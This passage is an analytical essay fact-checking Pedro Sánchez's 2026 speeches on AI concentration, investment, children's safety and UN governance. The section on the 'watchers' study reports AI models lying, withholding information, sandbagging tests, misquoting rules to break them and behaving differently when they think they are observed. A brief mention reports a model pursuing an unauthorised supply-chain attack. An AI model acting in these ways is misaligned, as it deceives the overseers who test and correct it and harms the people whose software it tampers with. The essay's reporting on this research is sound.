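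Even an accurate 60% would show little about how concentrated the market is. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. If five companies have 12% each, they contribute 5 × 144 = 720 points, and many small companies sharing the other 40% add little. If one of the five has 40% and the other four have 5% each, they contribute 1,700 points, so the market is far more concentrated even though the five still have 60%.

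S&P Global (2025) calculated this index for generative AI software and got 857, well under the 1,500 at which it considers a market moderately concentrated. The top eight vendors had 63% of revenue, but the number of vendors earning more than $10 million had risen from 78 to 138 in a year. This looks like a competitive market, which counts against Sánchez's talk of an oligarchy.

But many of those smaller vendors compete with one another while running their products on models and data centres owned by a few large companies. Sánchez would have done better to cite figures on who owns the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all of them American, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

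The investment figures are accurate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at 285.9 billion dollars in the United States, 20.9 billion in Europe and 12.4 billion in China, which gives Sánchez's ratios of 14 and 23. But these figures count the money that AI companies in each country raised, including money from abroad, so it isn't quite right that the American private sector invested the whole sum. For example, the Japanese company SoftBank led OpenAI's 40-billion-dollar funding round. The comparison with China is also misleading on its own because it leaves out government funds, which put an estimated 184 billion dollars into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

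Sánchez then said that 286 billion dollars was equivalent to 17% of Spain's gross domestic product. The correct figure is about 14%, based on the GDP of just over 2 trillion dollars that he had cited in Dubai that February. Spain's GDP in 2025 was about 1.7 trillion euros, so somebody almost certainly divided dollars by euros. The mistake makes little difference to his argument, since one country's AI companies did raise a sum equal to about a seventh of Spain's annual output.

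He also asked how much of this money had gone into safety and said, without giving a figure, that he was sure the amount was minuscule. He is probably right that the share was small, but companies do not publish a breakdown, and a UN body could usefully ask them for one.

### The "watchers" study

Sánchez closed with what he called a disturbing discovery by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. He said that the most advanced models call the humans who monitor them "watchers" in their internal reasoning, and act differently when they know someone is observing them.

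The study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, from September 2025, examined whether training could prevent scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers mainly tested two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models were not yet capable of elaborate schemes, so the researchers counted simpler "covert actions", such as lying, withholding information, and deliberately breaking rules or doing badly in a test, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

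Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo wrote rules against scheming and trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about the rules before acting. They then ran 26 kinds of test on the models, most of them quite different from the training. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. In some cases a model misquoted the rules to justify breaking them.

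The training also made the models mention more often that they were probably in a test. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common if they removed these remarks and rarer if they added them. So part of the improvement may have come from the models thinking they were being tested, and nobody knows how much of it would last in ordinary use.

Sánchez was therefore right about the more important of his two points. Models behaved differently when they thought they were being tested, and the editing experiment is good evidence that this belief was a cause. He was also roughly right about "watchers", but he made the word sound more sinister than it is. It was one of several odd terms in the models' reasoning, along with "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage". These terms worried the researchers because people may stop being able to follow what a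 model is planning.

Sánchez left out the study's main result, a roughly thirtyfold fall in covert actions after training. He also exaggerated when he spoke of the most powerful AI in history deciding for itself when to follow the rules. The researchers had designed the tests to tempt the models into misbehaving, the models did so fairly rarely even before the training, and o3 was a year old by the time he spoke.

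Later evidence makes his concern look more reasonable. The panel he was addressing reported in July 2026 that leading models were getting better at recognising tests, so the problem in the Apollo study is growing. In October, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

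Sánchez wished the panel's experts luck and told them that the future of the species was at stake, adding "No pressure." He also said that "we are not going to be 'watchers'" who merely note what AI does, but the panel's job is to observe and report. The study also suggests that the world needs more good observers, since a developer's own tests become less reliable when models can recognise them. A UN framework could help by getting companies to let outside experts study how their models behave in real use, though Sánchez didn't propose this.

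### Whether Spain is in the race

In Madrid Sánchez said that Spain's ambition was "not to participate in the artificial intelligence race" but to make a humble contribution to responsible AI. Two months earlier, in New Delhi, he had said that Spain wanted to be at the forefront and that it ranked sixth in the world in AI adoption and competitiveness. He had also cited a plan for an AI gigafactory, led by the telecoms company Telefónica, as a sign of Spain's ambition. The EU uses "gigafactory" to mean a data centre with around 100,000 advanced chips for training very large models. It had not yet chosen the sites.

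Sánchez did not say which ranking he meant. It was probably a Microsoft estimate from January 2026 of how many working-age people use generative AI, in which Spain came sixth. Adoption has little to do with competitiveness. Stanford HAI, for example, ranks the United States only 24th for adoption. Spain is not on Stanford HAI's list of the fifteen countries with the most private AI investment in 2025, which ends with Sweden at 970 million dollars. Spain had 33 newly funded AI companies that year, compared with 1,953 in the United States.

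On these numbers, his Madrid remarks are closer to the truth, since Spain is not competing to build the most capable models and could not afford to. But Spain is trying to improve its position by lobbying for a gigafactory. Much of the difference probably comes from the audiences, which were companies and investors in New Delhi and independent scientists in Madrid.

The two speeches can be reconciled, and Sánchez came close to doing so when he complained of silent colonialism. If Europe has 5% of the computing power and depends on foreign companies for the rest, building its own data centres is a sensible response. A government can do this while asking for rules that would also bind its own companies. But other governments can use the same reasoning. If each builds more capacity to avoid depending on others, the race speeds up and developers have less time to solve the problem of control.

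## Dubai, Geneva and New York, 2026: children and the owners of technology companies

In Madrid, Sánchez complained that a few companies were deciding how AI develops. In Dubai, Geneva and New York, he and his digital minister also argued that companies should answer for the harm AI and social media do, above all to children.

### The five measures announced in Dubai

Sánchez spoke at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 3 February 2026, two weeks before New Delhi. He called social media a "failed state", a phrase he repeated in Madrid, and announced five measures, most only loosely connected with AI.

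| Measure | Connection with AI | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of 16 for social media, with effective age checks | Slight: it concerns social networks, not chatbots | Still in preparation in September 2026 |
| Criminal liability for executives who fail to remove illegal or hateful content | Slight, unless AI produced the content | Law on executives' accountability under negotiation in July 2026 |
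| A new crime of manipulating algorithms to amplify illegal content | Considerable: platforms use AI to choose what people see | Law on "transparent algorithms" under negotiation in July 2026 |
| A "hate and polarisation footprint" showing how far each platform spreads hatred | Slight | The government presented a tool for this in March 2026 |
| Investigation of Grok, TikTok and Instagram | Direct for Grok, an AI chatbot | The government asked prosecutors to act in February 2026 |

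La Moncloa's *Spain, together with around twenty countries and organisations, launches the International Coalition* (2026) described the negotiations on 7 July, while they were still going on. On 22 September Sánchez said Spain was preparing the age limit, according to Noticia's *Санчес призвал к глобальному контролю над ИИ* (2026). His coalition lacks a majority in parliament, so he needs other parties' votes.

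EU law also limits what Spain can do alone. The European Commission supervises the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act, and several of them have their European headquarters in Ireland. A member state can choose a minimum age, but it cannot easily impose extra duties on a company established in another member state.

The case for holding companies responsible for AI is strongest with Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and runs on his social network, X. Around the turn of the year, people used it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. EU law normally protects a platform from liability for what users post until the platform knows the material is illegal. That protection makes much less sense when the company's own system produced the image. In February, the Spanish government asked prosecutors to investigate X, Meta and TikTok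 over AI-generated sexual images of children, though the prosecutors decide whether to bring a case.

The age limit would do little about AI, because a 14-year-old who could not open an Instagram account could still talk to a chatbot for hours. Some of the most serious complaints about AI and children concern chatbots. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits from American families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides.

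### The replies of Musk and Durov

In Dubai Sánchez had also accused Musk of spreading disinformation about Spain's decision to give legal status to about 500,000 migrants. Musk replied on X that Sánchez was a "tyrant and traitor to the people of Spain" and later called him a fascist, without arguing against the measures in either post.

Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, gave his arguments the next day in a message to its users in Spain, warning that the country could become a surveillance state. He had a personal interest, because French judges had placed him under formal investigation in 2024 over crimes that people committed using Telegram. He denies wrongdoing.

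His first objection, that age checks threaten everyone's anonymity, had merit because a platform can't find out which users are under 16 without checking the adults too. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. Sánchez had also given people some reason to worry at Davos in January 2025, when he proposed linking every social media account to a European digital identity, so that users could keep a nickname but the authorities could identify them if they committed a crime.

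The EU has been developing a safer way to check someone's age. A person proves their age once, and the app then confirms to a website only that they are old enough, without sharing their name or date of birth. How well this protects people depends on whether the organisation that issues the proof can see where they use it, and on whether governments later expand what the app does.

Durov's best argument was that executives who feared prosecution would remove far too much. If an executive could go to prison for leaving a post up but faced no penalty for deleting it, the company would delete anything doubtful. Sánchez made this problem worse by including "hateful" content, since much hateful speech is legal. Spain could largely avoid this problem by prosecuting only executives who knowingly ignore a court order.

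Durov was less convincing on algorithms, where he said governments would end up dictating what people see. Sánchez had proposed punishing the amplification of illegal content, which leaves companies free to rank everything else as they like. Durov finally complained that a government could use a vague definition of hatred to label its critics as divisive. That is a fair worry about any official measure of "polarisation", although a published score does less damage than a criminal penalty.

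Sánchez answered with a joke based on a line that people often wrongly attribute to *Don Quixote*: let the techno-oligarchs bark, Sancho, it's a sign that we are riding. "Techno-oligarchs" is his term for the owners of the largest technology companies, whom he accuses of holding too much power. The joke addressed none of Durov's objections. Durov had just helped Sánchez's case more than the joke did, by using his control of a messaging service to send his political views to many Spaniards at once.

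### The children's coalition in Geneva

Spain took the argument to the UN in July, when its digital minister, Óscar López, launched the International Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence at the Global Dialogue. France, Kenya and the EU supported the initiative. "Let's not make the same mistakes with AI as we did with social media," López said at the launch.

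Seventeen countries on five continents joined: Austria, Brazil, Bulgaria, Canada, the Czech Republic, El Salvador, Estonia, France, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Luxembourg, Morocco, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain. Six institutions also joined: the European Commission, UNICEF, UNESCO, the UN human rights office, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's digital office, ODET. The United States and China did not join.

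The members commit to developing AI systems that are safe and respect children's rights. They also commit to sharing good practice, drawing on the Scientific Panel's work, and to giving children's views a significant role in how the systems that affect them are designed and governed. La Moncloa mentions no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties for inaction.

The first commitment is also an odd one for governments to make, since companies develop most of the AI that children use. The coalition plans to work with technology companies, but the Spanish government listed none among the founding members. Even without a treaty, governments could give the promise some force by buying AI systems for schools only if the developer had tested them for risks to children.

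The coalition refers to a binding treaty, the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, which all 17 of its countries have ratified. The convention obliges them to protect children from sexual exploitation and to take their views seriously, whatever the technology. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified it. Child protection is therefore one of the easier places to begin international cooperation on AI, because governments that disagree about nearly everything else have already accepted the basic obligations.

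López said that the Scientific Panel's first report confirmed children's exposure to manipulative algorithms, fake news, pornography and cyberbullying. He added his own conclusion, which the panel had not drawn, that the evidence "demands that we take action". He also listed Spain's measures, including work on a digital wallet for proving age and support for an EU-wide ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent. That ban would affect developers far more directly than anything in the coalition's document.

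### The case against self-regulation

Sánchez returned to New York in September for the opening of the General Assembly's new session. *Sánchez se vuelca en EEUU contra los tecno-oligarcas* (Muñoz, 2026) previewed the trip as a campaign against the techno-oligarchs and for the regulation of AI. On 21 September, Sánchez had a new national plan to point to, IA360. *Sánchez pide poner límites a la IA y señala a los "tecno-oligarcas"* (Euronews, 2026) quoted his justification for the plan, that "self-regulation does not work".

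He is right that companies have weak incentives to restrain themselves. A developer that delays a product to make it safer pays for the delay and may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from an unsafe product falls on people who never bought it. In January 2026, for example, xAI tightened Grok's rules on editing pictures of real people after a public outcry, and after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and the British regulator had opened an investigation.

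But companies also know their systems better than any regulator does, and several were testing their models for dangerous abilities before any law required it. Sánchez had conceded in April that regulation would be difficult without the companies' agreement. Companies should therefore do much of the testing, while somebody else sets the minimum standard and checks the results.

Bodies other than the UN can enforce rules on technology companies. The European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and in December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros for breaking the Digital Services Act. Later that month the United States barred five Europeans from entry, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the law. Spain could expect similar pressure if it prosecuted an American executive on its own, which gives Sánchez a practical reason to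 want allies.

### The forum on children and AI

Sánchez spoke on 22 September at a forum on protecting children in the age of AI, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had promoted alongside the Assembly. He called for a global alliance for responsible AI and told the techno-oligarchs that "our children" came before their business, according to Mosos Franco (2026) in *Sánchez reclama una alianza global para una IA responsable*. He said that a small group of them was concentrating power and wealth and shaping people's values and preferences, Noticia reported. He wanted governments, companies, schools and families to work together, and technology companies to answer for the consequences of their products.

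The EU has already agreed to part of this. A 2024 directive will let people claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI and including medically recognised damage to mental health, without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The rules cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A family would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. That is difficult when a child's depression may have several causes, although courts can presume some of this in technically complex cases. Liability is a more promising way to make companies answer for chatbots than the age limit.

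The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also took part in the forum. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025, and within weeks the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that a government can make companies act, but not how many children found a way back or whether those who stayed off were happier. Researchers disagree about how much harm social media does to the average teenager. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. An average can hide severe harm to a minority, however, and the objection to sexual images of children doesn't depend on such studies.

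"Our children" is a powerful slogan because almost nobody disagrees with it, and it justifies Sánchez's calls for age checks, safer design and compensation. But it has little bearing on who should own the data centres or how to keep control of very capable systems, the problems he had stressed in New Delhi and Madrid.

### Trump and "super intelligence"

Donald Trump addressed the same session of the Assembly. He disliked the name "artificial intelligence" and suggested "super intelligence" instead, according to Euronews' *Mientras Trump habla de "súper inteligencia" los líderes reunidos en la ONU* (2026). Other leaders asked for more controls after warnings from inside the industry and incidents in which AI had escaped human control. Trump rejected that approach, as his officials had in 2025.

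Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so it is misleading as a new name for all AI, including today's systems. The name also fits poorly with opposition to controls, because the more capable someone believes these systems are, the more reason they have to ask who can stop them.

Sánchez had avoided naming the United States in his speech on AI a year earlier, but this time he replied to Trump directly. El Plural's *Sánchez desmonta el discurso de Trump ante la ONU* (2026) reported that he called Trump's speech "not backed by facts and data" and disputed Trump's positions on Iran, climate change and AI. That criticism is stronger on climate change, where the basic facts are settled, than on AI. Facts can show that models recognise tests or that few countries have much computing power, but the two men mainly disagree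 about whether the UN or each national government should respond, which facts can't settle.

### The Assembly address and Harvard

Sánchez mainly defended the UN in his address to the General Assembly on 23 September. He wanted fairer representation on the Security Council and an end to the permanent members' veto, according to Anadolu's *Spanish prime minister calls for UN Security Council reform, condemns Gaza genocide*, which does not mention AI. Euronews' *Sánchez acusa a "fuerzas reaccionarias" de conspirar contra la ONU* (2026) and Público's *Sánchez confronta las políticas de Trump ante la ONU* (2026) led with his criticism of reactionary governments and of Trump's policies. *Sánchez señala a los líderes "egoístas, ignorantes y crueles"* (Álvarez Patilla, 2026) led with Sánchez's attack on selfish, ignorant and cruel leaders.

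Sánchez's demand to abolish the veto matters for his argument on AI, because he wants the UN to be the centre of AI governance but admitted that its most powerful body, the Security Council, is unfair. He has little chance of abolishing the veto, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, so each can block the loss of its own. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which is one advantage of having created the AI panel and Dialogue there.

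Sánchez supported his demand with the principle that "no country should be a judge in its own case", which he attributed to the Charter. The Charter requires a country that is party to a dispute to abstain, but only from votes on settling it peacefully, not from votes on sanctions or force. The principle also sums up well his case against self-regulation, in which a company judges the safety of its own product.

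On the evening of 24 September he spoke at Harvard, at a forum on the technology oligarchy as a threat to democracy. *Sánchez responde sobre corrupción, Pegasus y Zapatero a estudiantes de Harvard* (Álvarez Patilla, 2026) reports that students asked instead about corruption, Venezuela, the former Socialist prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero and the hacking of Sánchez's phone. He said that the cases against his wife and brother were "dirty politics", not corruption.

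The question about Sánchez's phone was relevant to the evening's subject. Someone had infected it in 2021 with Pegasus, spyware that an Israeli company sells to governments, and a Spanish judge shelved the investigation because Israel did not cooperate. A national court can therefore be unable to pursue a case when the company and the evidence are abroad, even if the victim is the prime minister. This supports his argument for international cooperation, but it also shows that such cooperation achieves little when the company's home country refuses to take part.

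The other questions reflect a common criticism in Spain, that Sánchez turns to international causes when he is in political trouble at home. The conservative People's Party, the main opposition, accused him of this over Gaza in 2025, and his campaign on AI could be criticized in the same way. When he speaks abroad, his audiences are friendlier and his opponents, such as Musk, are unpopular with his voters.

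The dates only partly fit. Sánchez called for AI regulation at the UN in September 2023, seven months before a judge opened the investigation into his wife. By then, Spain was already negotiating the EU's AI Act. His attacks on the owners of technology companies became prominent around his Davos speech in January 2025, when the scandals were well under way. But Musk had just helped Trump win an election and endorsed a far-right party in Germany, which gave a Socialist prime minister reason enough to attack him.

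Even if Sánchez benefits from changing the subject, that has no bearing on whether companies should be held responsible for the harm their products do. The criticism is stronger on results. He announced the age limit in Dubai in February, and more than seven months later he still described it in New York as a law that Spain was preparing.
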